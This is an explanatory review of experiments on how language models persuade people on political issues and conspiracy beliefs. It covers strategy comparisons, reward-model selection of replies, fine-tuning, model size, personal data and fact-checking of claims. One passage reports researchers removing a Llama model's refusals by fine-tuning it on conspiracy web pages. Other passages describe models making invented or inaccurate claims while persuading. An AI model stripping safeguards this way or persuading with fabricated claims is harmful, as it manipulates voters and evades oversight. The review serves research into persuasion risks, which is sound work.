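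In the team's regression, which compared conversations with equal numbers of claims, AI and humans did not clearly differ in persuasiveness when the restricted AI was excluded. When it was included, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, though the interval of −0.1 to 3.0 just includes zero. Claim density seems to explain much of why unrestricted AI is more persuasive than people, but it poorly predicts which is more persuasive when both write at the same speed.

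A cleaner experiment would hold length and delay constant and change only the number of claims. One model could write 300 words containing 4 claims, along with explanation and examples, and another could write 300 words containing 12 claims. The researchers would still have to decide what should replace the missing claims, because the replacement might persuade people too.

### Why many claims might persuade

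Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations and say their data can't distinguish between them.

The simplest explanation for why more factual claims make an argument more persuasive is that each new fact moves the listener a little, as new evidence would move a rational person weighing a question. The gain per claim can still shrink, since a fourth statistic about wind power adds less than the first. If this explanation is right, the content of the claims matters, and repeating the same point in new words should have little effect.

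Alternatively, most claims might have no effect, and a longer list might be more likely to include one that the listener cares about. Suppose that each claim independently has a 5% chance of mattering to the listener. Then 12 claims have a 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% chance of including one that does, and 37 claims have an 85% chance. This would also produce diminishing returns, so we can't distinguish the two explanations by the shape of the curve. But if people differed greatly in which facts moved them, a model that knew more about its listener should be able to pick the right ones. In the 2025 study, personal data made only a small difference, which counts somewhat against this explanation, unless the models were bad at using the data.

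The last possibility is that people take the number of arguments as a sign that a case is strong, even if they don't follow each claim. If so, a model could persuade with padding, and its choice of facts wouldn't matter much. The results for Grok 3 and for appeals to what other people think are hard to explain this way, because in both cases many claims came with relatively little persuasion. They are also hard to explain by simply adding up the effects of each claim, unless some claims count for much more than others.

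Researchers could separate these explanations by changing which claims an argument includes. If people are impressed by the number of claims, twelve trivial facts should work nearly as well as twelve relevant ones. If most of the effect comes from one well-chosen fact, participants who first said which considerations mattered to them should find a single claim about those considerations almost as persuasive as a long list. If claims add up, removing any relevant fact should make the argument slightly less persuasive.

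## Evidence compared with stories, values and emotion

Campaigners present facts, tell stories, appeal to voters' values and try to make people angry or hopeful. When language models try to persuade people, factual argument has usually changed more minds than the other approaches, but asking some newer models for still more facts seems to make them less persuasive.

### The eight strategies

Hackenburg and colleagues took most of the eight prompts in their 2025 study from research on how people persuade one another. The last column of this table gives the difference in persuasive effect between each prompt and the plain prompt, averaged over all three experiments.

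| Strategy | What the prompt asks for | Theory behind it | Points above or below the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | New facts, studies and expert opinion, with no emotional appeals | Evidence moves people toward the position it supports | +2.29 |
| Free mixture | Any of the other strategies, switching as needed | None of its own | +1.37 |
| Debate | Many kinds of reason, plus a rebuttal of every objection | Speakers in the UK Parliament persuade with a range of rhetorical devices | +1.26 |
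| Norms | Signs that similar or respected people support the policy | People follow what others do and approve of | +0.04 |
| Plain prompt | As much persuasion as possible, by any means | None | 0 |
| Storytelling | A short, emotional story about someone, with facts woven in | People absorbed in a story argue back less | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | Questions about the person's values, then a case built on them | People accept a policy more readily if it fits their own morals | −0.78 |
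| Deep canvassing | Open questions and careful listening before any argument | People reconsider when they feel heard | −1.53 |

On average, the information prompt moved opinions by 10.60 points and the plain prompt by 8.34, so asking for facts made the models 27% more persuasive. The storytelling and norms prompts were not measurably more or less persuasive than the plain prompt. The moral reframing and deep canvassing prompts were less persuasive than the plain prompt, by more than chance would explain.

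The ranking of the prompts varied across experiments. In the first conversation of the first experiment, which covered only ten issues, debate beat the plain prompt by 1.97 points and information beat it by 1.41. Information came first in the other three sets of conversations. Deep canvassing was 0.7 points behind the plain prompt in the second experiment but 3.5 points behind in the third, which used only commercial models. Perhaps stronger models lose more of their persuasive effect when they spend their turns listening.

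The ranking also applies only to opinions, since information came last for signatures in the second petition experiment.

The biggest caveat is that an AI carried out all eight strategies. To check that the models had followed their prompts, the team had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations for each strategy. The assigned strategy got the highest average score in every case, though no human checked these grades. A model can also follow a prompt but carry out the strategy badly. The storytelling prompt asked for a story about someone the model had recently spoken to online, so the model had to invent that person, while a human canvasser can talk about their own life. Deep canvassing uses up the opening turns on questions, and these conversations could last at most ten turns.

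Deep canvassing also has a good record with human canvassers. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found in a field experiment that door-to-door conversations durably reduced prejudice against transgender people. Listening may do more to reduce prejudice than to change views on building houses on green-belt car parks, one of the ten issues. People may also see AI as less empathic than humans. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore conclude only that these strategies worked less well than information when their models used them.

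Models also seem to favor factual argument without being asked to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) compared persuasion by language models and by people, and found that models rely mostly on logic and evidence, while people use more emotion, social testimony and norms. The 2025 ranking may partly reflect which kind of persuasion models are best at.

### Taking the facts away

Researchers can also test the importance of evidence by forbidding the model to use it. In the first of two experiments, Costello and colleagues had believers rate their confidence in a conspiracy theory from 0 to 100 before and after GPT-4 argued against it. They tested seven variations on the standard conversation, including a short version and a no-facts version. Most of the variations removed one possible reason for the standard conversation's success.

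| Version | Participants | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation with evidence and reasons | 333 | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Short replies | 137 | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
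| Participants rated the belief before giving their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| AI told to use no facts or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts or reasoning clearly differed from the standard conversation. It reduced belief by an estimated 7.2 points less (95% interval 2.8 to 11.4), after adjusting for people's initial beliefs. Even its 3.8-point reduction may overstate its effect, because this experiment had no control group. In the second experiment, people who talked about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, lowered their ratings by 1.4 points.

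Without facts, GPT-4 told more stories, drew more analogies and appealed more to empathy, all methods that supposedly work better on committed believers. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events in question, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. It also built about as much rapport as the standard version. The versions told to inform or to be brief built much less rapport but kept most of the evidence, and they were not detectably less persuasive.

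Differences between individual conversations fit this pattern. The team had GPT-4o rate each opening message for 16 persuasion techniques, which they grouped into five families. Belief fell a further 4.9 points when the message scored one standard deviation higher on evidence and rebuttal, and a further 3.2 points when it cited more sources and experts. Rapport, stories and empathy had almost no association with the change in belief.

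The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and tested whether the effect required a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and by 11.8 after one tailored message. Relative to the control group, the message had about 79% of the conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%), even though it left no time for rapport to develop.

These results may not fully apply to politics. A conspiracy theory makes claims about what happened, so a fact can contradict it directly. But whether undocumented immigrants should pay in-state tuition depends partly on what people think is fair, and statistics can't settle that.

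*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Chatbots argued for one of two leading candidates, and some were instructed to avoid facts and evidence. That instruction cut the persuasive effect by more than half in Canada, according to Science in Poland, and by 78% in Poland, as co-author Gabriela Czarnek told Polskie Radio.

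The results for how people said they would vote were less consistent. In Canada, talking with a chatbot that supported the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, made people 7.2 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him. The increase was only 2.5 points with a version that didn't use facts. The two versions didn't differ significantly for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland. The Polish experiment divided about 2,100 people among four versions of the chatbot and two candidates, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Facts clearly affected how people felt about the candidates, but the evidence that they affected intended votes comes mainly from one candidate in one country.

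### Asking newer models for more facts

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object to experiments that tell a model to avoid facts, because working around the ban may also make it argue worse in other ways. They instead compared a plain request to persuade with the information prompt from the 2025 study, using seven newer models.

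Their first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants. The chatbots argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition, or against raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15. The second experiment, in November, had 6,157 participants, and the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view on one of these two issues. In both, the researchers measured the increase in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, compared with a control group, so the results aren't comparable with points on the 0–100 scale.

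| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

Averaged across models, the information prompt had no advantage in either experiment. Chen and colleagues conclude that it makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less persuasive, with mixed effects on Gemini. The evidence is stronger for GPT's loss than for the gains. In the first experiment, each difference has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, so the gains for Claude and Grok could easily be chance, while GPT-4.1's loss of 4.4 points probably isn't. GPT-5's loss in the second experiment was even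 larger. If later GPT models respond the same way, the 2026 comparison with human experts may have understated how persuasive GPT-5.4 can be, because it tested the model only with the information prompt.

The benchmark's other results were more uniform. In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for in-state tuition by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, their effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a campaign ad. The ad figure is less certain because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers adapted a result from their earlier study. Claude was the most persuasive model in both experiments, and Grok was generally the least.

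All the models in the second experiment were also more persuasive when they argued for the liberal position. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an effect of 26.2 points when it argued for liberal positions and 11.8 points for conservative ones. But the chatbots always argued against participants' existing views, so the two figures come from different groups, and conservatives in this sample may have been easier to persuade on these issues.

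To look for reasons why some conversations worked better, the researchers had GPT-5 mini compare batches of them and suggest explanations, then condensed these into ten strategies. GPT-5.2 rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each strategy. Calls to action, such as urging someone to phone their state representative, had the strongest link with opinion change, with each extra rating point associated with 0.38 points more change on a five-point scale. Named sources and numbers had almost no link (0.007), and challenging or rebutting the person had a negative one (−0.33).

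These correlations are weak evidence about what persuades people, because the chatbot adapts to each person. It may suggest phoning a representative because someone has already been persuaded, or keep rebutting them because they still disagree. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The ratings by Costello and colleagues are less affected because they cover only the opening message, which the model wrote before the participant had replied.

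The benchmark may be consistent with the experiments that removed facts. A model with almost no evidence may persuade badly, while a model that already uses plenty may gain little from more. In the 2025 study, the plain prompt produced only 1.6 to 4.3 claims per conversation, which left a lot of room to add more. If newer models supply more facts without being asked, the information prompt has less to add and may displace something useful. In the benchmark, it increased the use of sources and numbers but reduced appeals to moral values.

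The choice of issues may also matter. Americans have argued about the minimum wage for decades, so a chatbot may find few facts that are new to them. In the 2025 study, the information prompt's advantage was also smaller on the ten issues in the first conversation than on the much larger set in the second. But the first conversation used weaker models, so the issues may not explain the difference.

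### Emotional appeals

None of the eight prompts in the 2025 study is purely emotional. The storytelling prompt comes closest, but it also calls for relevant facts. A cleaner test keeps an argument's content the same and changes only its emotional tone.

*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) describes such a test, in which researchers used language models to vary the emotional intensity of English and German arguments, some of them from political debates, while preserving their meaning. People then judged how convincing each version was compared with a reference argument. In more than half of cases, the emotional tone made no difference. In the rest, it helped more often than it hurt. People can find an argument convincing without changing their minds, but the result suggests that emotion can make an argument more convincing when its reasons stay the same. This is compatible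 with the poor results of the no-facts chatbot, which had to use emotion in place of reasons.

In *Mind What You Ask For* (2025), researchers prompted models to write emotional or rational arguments and analyzed the resulting texts. As expected, the emotional texts scored higher on linguistic signs of emotion, but they also scored higher on signs of rational persuasion. The researchers didn't test whether the texts persuaded anyone, but if the emotional prompt did change more minds, the cause could be either the emotion or the reasoning.

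Models may rarely use the emotional appeals that worry people most. In the election experiments, the chatbots seldom stirred up anger, applied social pressure or quoted personal testimony, according to Polskie Radio. Their success with facts is therefore weak evidence of how well a model trained to provoke anger or fear would do.

### Facts and political identity

These experiments bear on the older dispute over motivated reasoning, the idea that people judge evidence by whether it suits their group. According to the rival informational view, people who disagree still shift their views in the same direction when they see the same evidence.

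A simple version of the informational view uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence. It multiplies a person's odds that something is true by how much likelier the evidence would be if it were true:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a supporter of a policy thinks it has a 60% chance of working and an opponent thinks it has a 20% chance. Both then learn of a successful trial, a result they consider three times as likely if the policy works as if it doesn't. The supporter's odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of 82%. The opponent's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of 43%. They still disagree, but both now think the policy is more likely to work than they did before. A motivated reasoner who opposed the policy would find a reason to dismiss the trial and stay near 20%.

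The AI experiments mostly fit the informational view. In the 2025 study, the average conversation moved participants by 9.4 points overall and by 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed. Opponents have more room to move, so this doesn't show that they weigh evidence more fairly, but it suggests that they don't ignore it. Commitment may weaken the effect of evidence, but it doesn't eliminate it. In the second conspiracy experiment, belief fell by 9.8 points relative to the control group even among people who called the theory very important to their worldview. It fell by 14.7 points among everyone else, but the difference could be due to chance. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family most shared the belief, it fell by 7.3 points.

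The ranking of the eight strategies is weaker evidence against motivated reasoning. If identity mattered most, moral reframing and norms should have persuaded people more than information did. They didn't, but the models may have used those strategies poorly.

It is also unclear how facts persuade. The Elaboration Likelihood Model, an influential theory, holds that people change their minds either by thinking through an argument or by responding to surface cues, such as how expert the speaker sounds. If facts work by making people think, getting people to think harder should make arguments more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tried to encourage such thinking by having people interact with a language model, but this was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

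Trust in the speaker also affects persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but so could the informational view. Someone who expects a biased source to report a successful trial whether or not the policy works should give that report a likelihood ratio close to 1 and hardly change their mind.

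Most of these conversations were private, with a chatbot that didn't openly belong to either side. In ordinary politics, people hear facts from party leaders, friends and news outlets they already like or dislike, and they can avoid sources they don't trust. Identity may therefore have more influence outside these experiments on whether people hear a fact and whether they accept it.

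## Training for persuasion compared with model size and personal data

Besides changing the prompt, a campaign with more time or money could train a model to persuade, pay for a larger one or buy data about voters. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much each of these adds to the persuasive effect:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies of open Llama models | 2.32 points |
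| Reward model picks the replies of commercial models | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning Llama models on successful conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Ten times more computing in pre-training | 1.59 |
| Personal data about the listener | 0.43 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 and 3.60 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Adding a reward model to an existing chatbot costs far less than pre-training a new model with ten times the compute.

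### Imitating successful conversations

The researchers took their examples for supervised fine-tuning from the first experiment. They excluded conversations with six models that had persuaded people less, on average, than a single written message from GPT-4o. For the remaining conversations, they used an equation to predict each participant's final opinion from their initial opinion, the issue, age, party, trust in AI and several other factors. They kept the quarter of conversations in which opinions moved furthest beyond the prediction, using 9,270 for training and 1,032 for testing.

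The team then fine-tuned two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, on these examples. Fine-tuning increased persuasion by only 0.26 points (95% interval −0.17 to 0.69), although the models made slightly more claims and participants felt they had learned slightly more.

One possible reason is that conversations often succeed because of the listener. Suppose that the quality of a conversation shifts final opinions with a standard deviation of 2 points, and everything else about the participant shifts them with a standard deviation of 15. The top quarter of conversations, ranked by final opinion, would mostly involve unusually receptive people. Those conversations would be only about 0.3 points more persuasive than average, so a model that imitated them perfectly would improve by only that much.

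Most of the examples must also have come from GPT-4o, which was the model used for every conversation in the second round of the first experiment. The larger Llama model was already about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so training it to imitate those examples could improve it only a little.

### A reward model that picks replies

The reward model was a copy of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation off after the first turn, the second turn and so on, and trained the model to predict from each fragment how far the person's opinion would move by the end. They also trained it to predict the person's next message, whether the person would give the latest reply a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation. They added these tasks to keep the model from memorizing its training data.

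At each turn of a conversation, it then chose among the persuading model's drafts by this rule:

chosen reply = the rᵢ with the largest R(h, rᵢ), for i = 1, …, k

Here h is the conversation so far, r₁ to rₖ are the drafts, and R is the opinion change that the reward model predicts by the end of the conversation. The number of drafts, k, was 12 in the second experiment and 20 in the third.

Suppose that k is 3 and a participant has just written that net zero will raise their heating bills. The drafts and scores might be:

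| Draft | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| "Insulating a typical home can cut its heating bill by a fifth." | 6.4 points |
| "What worries you most about your bills?" | 3.1 |
| "Think of the world your grandchildren will live in." | 4.8 |

The participant would see only the sentence about insulation. A question can still score highest if the reward model predicts that it will lead to a better argument later, because the score covers the whole conversation.

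This procedure selects among draft replies without changing the persuading model's weights, so it works on commercial models whose weights are secret. However, it can't produce a reply better than the best draft. The 2025 study didn't try reinforcement learning.

All the drafts at a given turn also followed the same randomly assigned strategy, so the reward model couldn't pick a list of facts over a story. Hackenburg and colleagues think it would do better if it could choose between strategies, and they regard their results as a lower bound.

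### Where the 51% comes from

The reward model clearly improved both Llama models, but its effect on commercial models was smaller and less consistent. The researchers couldn't fine-tune most of the commercial models, so their fine-tuning cells in the table are empty.

| Model | No persuasion training | Fine-tuning | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
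| Llama, 405 billion | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.38 | – | 8.09 | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), second experiment | 8.55 | – | 8.40 | – |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 11.44 | – | 11.50 | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), third experiment | 8.62 | – | 8.89 | – |
| Grok 3 | 9.05 | – | 9.66 | – |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 10.51 | – | 11.78 | – |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.76 | – | 12.74 | – |

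In their abstract, Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive. They don't show the calculation, but the number matches the small Llama model's gain from the reward model, which raised its persuasive effect from 5.93 to 8.97 points. The average gain across both Llama models was smaller, at 2.32 points on a baseline of 7.3, or 32%. For commercial models it was 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8, or about 6%. The reward model also made the Llama models' claims slightly less accurate.

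Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained less because their replies are more consistent, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. Selection does gain less when drafts vary less. If the drafts' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 12 will average about 1.6 points above the mean. With a standard deviation of half a point, it will average only 0.8 points above. Generating more drafts would make up little of the difference, since the best of 20 averages only 1.9 standard deviations above the mean.

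The reward model was trained largely on conversations with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, yet that version showed no clear gain in either experiment. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the reward model was inaccurate on unfamiliar models. GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o gained about a point each in the third experiment, so strong models can still benefit a little.

### A small model that matched GPT-4o

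With the reward model, the small Llama model had a persuasive effect of 8.97 points, compared with 8.55 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in the same experiment. GPT-4o took roughly 50 times as much computing to pre-train, by the study's estimates. Many open models are small enough to run on a laptop, and Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that even people with limited computing could build a highly persuasive model and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones.

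However, the small model relied on a fine-tuned GPT-4o, which read the conversation and scored 12 drafts at every turn. The whole system therefore required running both models. Someone who wanted to avoid commercial models would have to train a small reward model instead, and the study didn't test whether that works. They would also need data like the study's 56,283 conversations with paid participants.

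### Training a model in stages

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested whether training that changes a model's weights can make it more persuasive. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that others had modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they first fine-tuned it on web pages about conspiracy theories, which removed the remaining refusals. They then fine-tuned it on pairs of claims and arguments that the AI company Anthropic had collected for its persuasion research.

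The third stage was preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Each pair held two arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' ratings by over 2 points more than the other. The training minimizes the average of this quantity:

(log [p(w) / p₀(w)] − log [p(l) / p₀(l)] − 1/(2τ))²

Here w is the more persuasive argument and l the less persuasive one, p is the probability the model now gives an argument, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The training makes w more likely relative to l until the gap reaches a target set by τ. Like the 2025 reward model, this method learns from which arguments changed minds, but it updates the weights of the model that writes the arguments.

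The 835 participants, all US residents, each read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico and whether to keep the penny. They rated their agreement before and after each text. One group read a single neutral sentence per issue, and the others read arguments that a model had tailored to their age, politics, values and other details.

| Text | Participants | Average change in agreement |
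|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 156 | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 164 | 0.103 |
| Llama after conspiracy and persuasion training | 175 | 0.178 |
| Llama after all three stages | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Persuasion training increased the change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with conspiracy training alone. Preference optimization added 0.03, which was not significant. Dalmiere and colleagues point out that this result doesn't prove preference optimization useless, and their results are consistent with a gain nearly as large as the one from persuasion training. The preference pairs also came from the same dataset as the previous stage, so they may have taught the model little new.

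Fine-tuning appears to have worked here after failing in 2025, but the baselines were very different. In 2025, the untuned models were already competent chatbots instructed to persuade. The baseline here was a model trained to continue conspiracy websites, so some of the gain may come from learning to write an ordinary argument. A group that read texts from the original Llama model would have helped settle this.

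The measurements are also open to doubt. GPT-4, with a persuasive prompt and personal data, did no better than a neutral sentence, whereas a written message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points in the 2025 study. In a supplementary analysis, GPT-4 did much better than the neutral sentence whether opening opinions were low, middle or high, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical averages in the table. The researchers didn't preregister the experiment and measured opinions only immediately after each text.

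### Model size

To compare models of different sizes, Hackenburg and colleagues used the amount of computing in pre-training. For open models, their figures follow a standard approximation:

computing ≈ 6 × parameters × word fragments in the training data

The largest Llama model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion word fragments, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Across 17 models without persuasion training, each tenfold increase in training computation came with 1.59 more points of persuasion (interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among the open models that had all received the same chat training, the increase was 1.83 points.

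The small gains from each tenfold increase in computing add up. In the first experiment, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had a persuasive effect of 1.24 points, and the largest Llama had one of 8.70. That gap of about 7.5 points, over a 5,000-fold difference in computing, is larger than any gain from training or personal data. The paper's claim that size matters less than post-training therefore applies to the near future, when another tenfold increase in computing will be very expensive.

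The next tenfold increase in computing may also add less than 1.59 points. From the Llama model with 70 billion parameters to the one with 405 billion, computing rose almost sixfold and persuasion rose by 0.75 points, or about 1 point per tenfold increase. That difference is small enough to be chance, and the researchers found no clear evidence that a curve fits their data better than a straight line.

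For commercial models, the estimate is 0.32 points per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. This is compatible with either no effect of size or an effect as large as the one among open models. Differences in the companies' post-training make the estimate less reliable. The amounts of computing are also uncertain, and the study gives two figures for GPT-4o that differ by a factor of four.

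### Two versions of GPT-4o

The best evidence that post-training matters for commercial models comes from two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version (interval 2.91 to 4.09). From their trend line, the researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in computing would add 3.19 points. They conclude that post-training can outweigh a very large increase in size. However, the 3.50-point difference includes conversations in which the reward model picked the replies. Without those, the difference is 3.15 points, so it is safer to call the two gains about equal.

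Random assignment shows that the newer version was more persuasive, but not which change in training made it so. Even if the two versions are the same size, as the researchers believe, OpenAI could have changed the example conversations, the human ratings, the length of replies and much else, and it hasn't published a full account. The newer version may have been more persuasive partly because it made far more claims when it had the information prompt, but it isn't known what made it produce more claims.

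The first experiment of the 2025 study contains a cleaner example. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their generic chat training to Qwen1.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the resulting model had an effect of 6.26 points. Alibaba's own chat version had an effect of 8.68 points. Both versions have the same size and pre-training, so the 2.4-point difference comes from post-training. The comparison still doesn't show which part of Alibaba's training helped, and nothing in the study suggests that Alibaba or OpenAI was trying to make its model more persuasive.

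### Personal data

Personal data added only 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%, despite concern about microtargeting. The researchers put the person's opinion and reasons in the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations that included such data, or gave the data to the reward model. None of these methods added as much as 1 point in any experiment.

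In the second experiment, personal data added about 0.9 points to the Llama models when a reward model picked the replies, and at most 0.25 when it didn't. The third experiment found the reverse, with gains of 0.35 points with a reward model and 0.77 without one. The pattern in the second experiment may therefore be chance, rather than a sign that personal data helps more in judging a reply than in writing one.

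Stafford notes in *Language models are persuasive* that other studies have also found little or no effect of personalization. Dalmiere and colleagues, however, cite a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which the odds of persuasion rose by 81%, as evidence that personalization is decisive. That figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it, so it doesn't separate the effect of the data from the effect of replacing a person with a model.

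Hackenburg and colleagues take the small effect as evidence that people differ little in which arguments persuade them. But their experiments may understate the value of tailoring, because the models without personal data could still learn about people during the conversation. Over seven turns, people usually say what bothers them, and the model can respond to it. The 0.43 points measure only what personal data adds to this. As the researchers point out, even a gain this small could matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people. But it would have to be worth the price of the data.

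### Conversation and written messages

A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points. Hackenburg and colleagues describe these gains as 41% and 52%. The 52% figure is right, but GPT-4o's message had an effect of 6.1 points, so a gain of 2.94 points is an increase of 48%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of back-and-forth. A seven-turn conversation usually contains much more than 200 words from the model and takes longer, so the extra arguments may have persuaded people, rather than the chance to reply. A fairer test would have one group read all the arguments from somebody else's conversation.

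The advantage of conversation also seems to have disappeared within a month. When the team recontacted participants from the first experiment, the remaining effects were nearly the same:

| | Immediately | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.80 points | 3.17 points |
| Message by GPT-4o | 6.05 | 3.00 |

The conversation's effect faded significantly more than the message's. The group that read messages was small, so conversation could still have been ahead by a point or more after a month. But for a campaign that cares about opinions on polling day, a short message may be almost as good as a conversation.

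### Combining the methods

The researchers also estimated how persuasive a model could be if someone combined the best model, prompt, training and use of personal data. They again used a random forest, here to predict each configuration's effect, and looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. Those conversations had an actual effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed with the stance, the effect was about 26 points.

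GPT-4.5 with the information prompt had already reached 15.5 points in the third experiment. Asking a strong commercial model for facts therefore seems to provide most of the available gain, with reward models and personal data adding little. Persuasion training matters more to someone limited to a weaker open model.

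## What counts as an inaccurate claim

In the 2025 study, a claim counted as inaccurate if a fact-checking model scored it 50 or lower on a scale from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the same rule a year later. A low score can reflect several problems, and a misleading claim can still get a high score.

### Ways a claim can go wrong

| Problem | Example | What is wrong |
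|---|---|---|
| False claim | "Britain emits more carbon dioxide than Germany." | Germany emits far more. |
| Outdated figure | "Coal supplies 40% of Britain's electricity." | This was about right in 2012, but the last coal plant closed in 2024. |
| Unsupported claim | "Most MPs privately think the 2050 target is too slow." | It may be true, but nobody has good evidence either way. |
| Invented source | "The Royal Institute for Home Energy found that insulation pays for itself in four years." | The institute doesn't exist. |
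| True but misleading claim | "Britain has halved its emissions since 1990." | This leaves out the emissions from making goods that Britain imports. |
| Lie | A minister has read a forecast that bills will rise, and tells voters it shows they will fall. | The minister knows the statement is false. |

These problems can overlap. Insulation might pay for itself in four years even though the institute is invented. Whether a statement is a lie also depends on what the speaker knows, so the minister's statement would be an honest mistake if the minister had misread the forecast.

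It is hard to tell what a language model knows. One test would be to ask the same model a neutral question about the forecast. If it answered correctly but gave the false version when persuading, ignorance would be a poor explanation. This uncertainty doesn't affect the 2025 study's scores, which apply to statements regardless of what the model knew, so a fabricated statistic and an honest error count the same.

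*GauntletScore* (2026), a report on automated fact-checking, cites a public database of 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content. In one, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $5,000 for citing a case that doesn't exist. Newer models still make unsupported claims, even when they have the source document to work from. On an October 2026 leaderboard, hallucination rates for the latest models from four leading companies, including OpenAI and Google, ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. In such tests, "unsupported" means that the document doesn't back up the claim, so the claim could still be true.

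### From a conversation to an accuracy share

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the models' claims in two steps. First, GPT-4o listed the fact-checkable claims in each message. They told it to skip very obvious statements and to rewrite each claim so that it made sense on its own, keeping any country, date, source or qualification. Then gpt-4o-search-preview, a version of GPT-4o that can search the web, scored each claim, briefly explained the score and cited its sources. They told it to check claims about the UK specifically for the UK, not the US.

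Suppose a model argues for net zero over several messages. At one point it writes "we've already halved our emissions", which the first step would expand into a complete claim. The full list might look like this:

| Extracted claim | Score | Above 50? |
|---|---|---|
| The UK halved its greenhouse gas emissions between 1990 and 2022. | 96 | Yes |
| The UK economy grew by more than half between 1990 and 2022. | 94 | Yes |
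| Wind supplied more than a quarter of UK electricity in 2024. | 88 | Yes |
| The Royal Institute for Home Energy found that insulation pays for itself in four years. | 50 | No |
| Coal supplied 40% of UK electricity in 2024. | 3 | No |

Three of the five claims score above 50, so the conversation's accuracy share is 3 / 5 = 60%. If the insulation claim had scored 51, the share would have been 80%.

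To compare models, the researchers averaged these shares across conversations, so a conversation with one claim counted as much as a conversation with 40. If a second conversation contained only one claim, and it was accurate, the average would be (60 + 100) / 2 = 80%, although only four of the six claims (67%) were accurate. The two figures were close in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data, where the average share was 96.2% and 95.7% of all claims were accurate.

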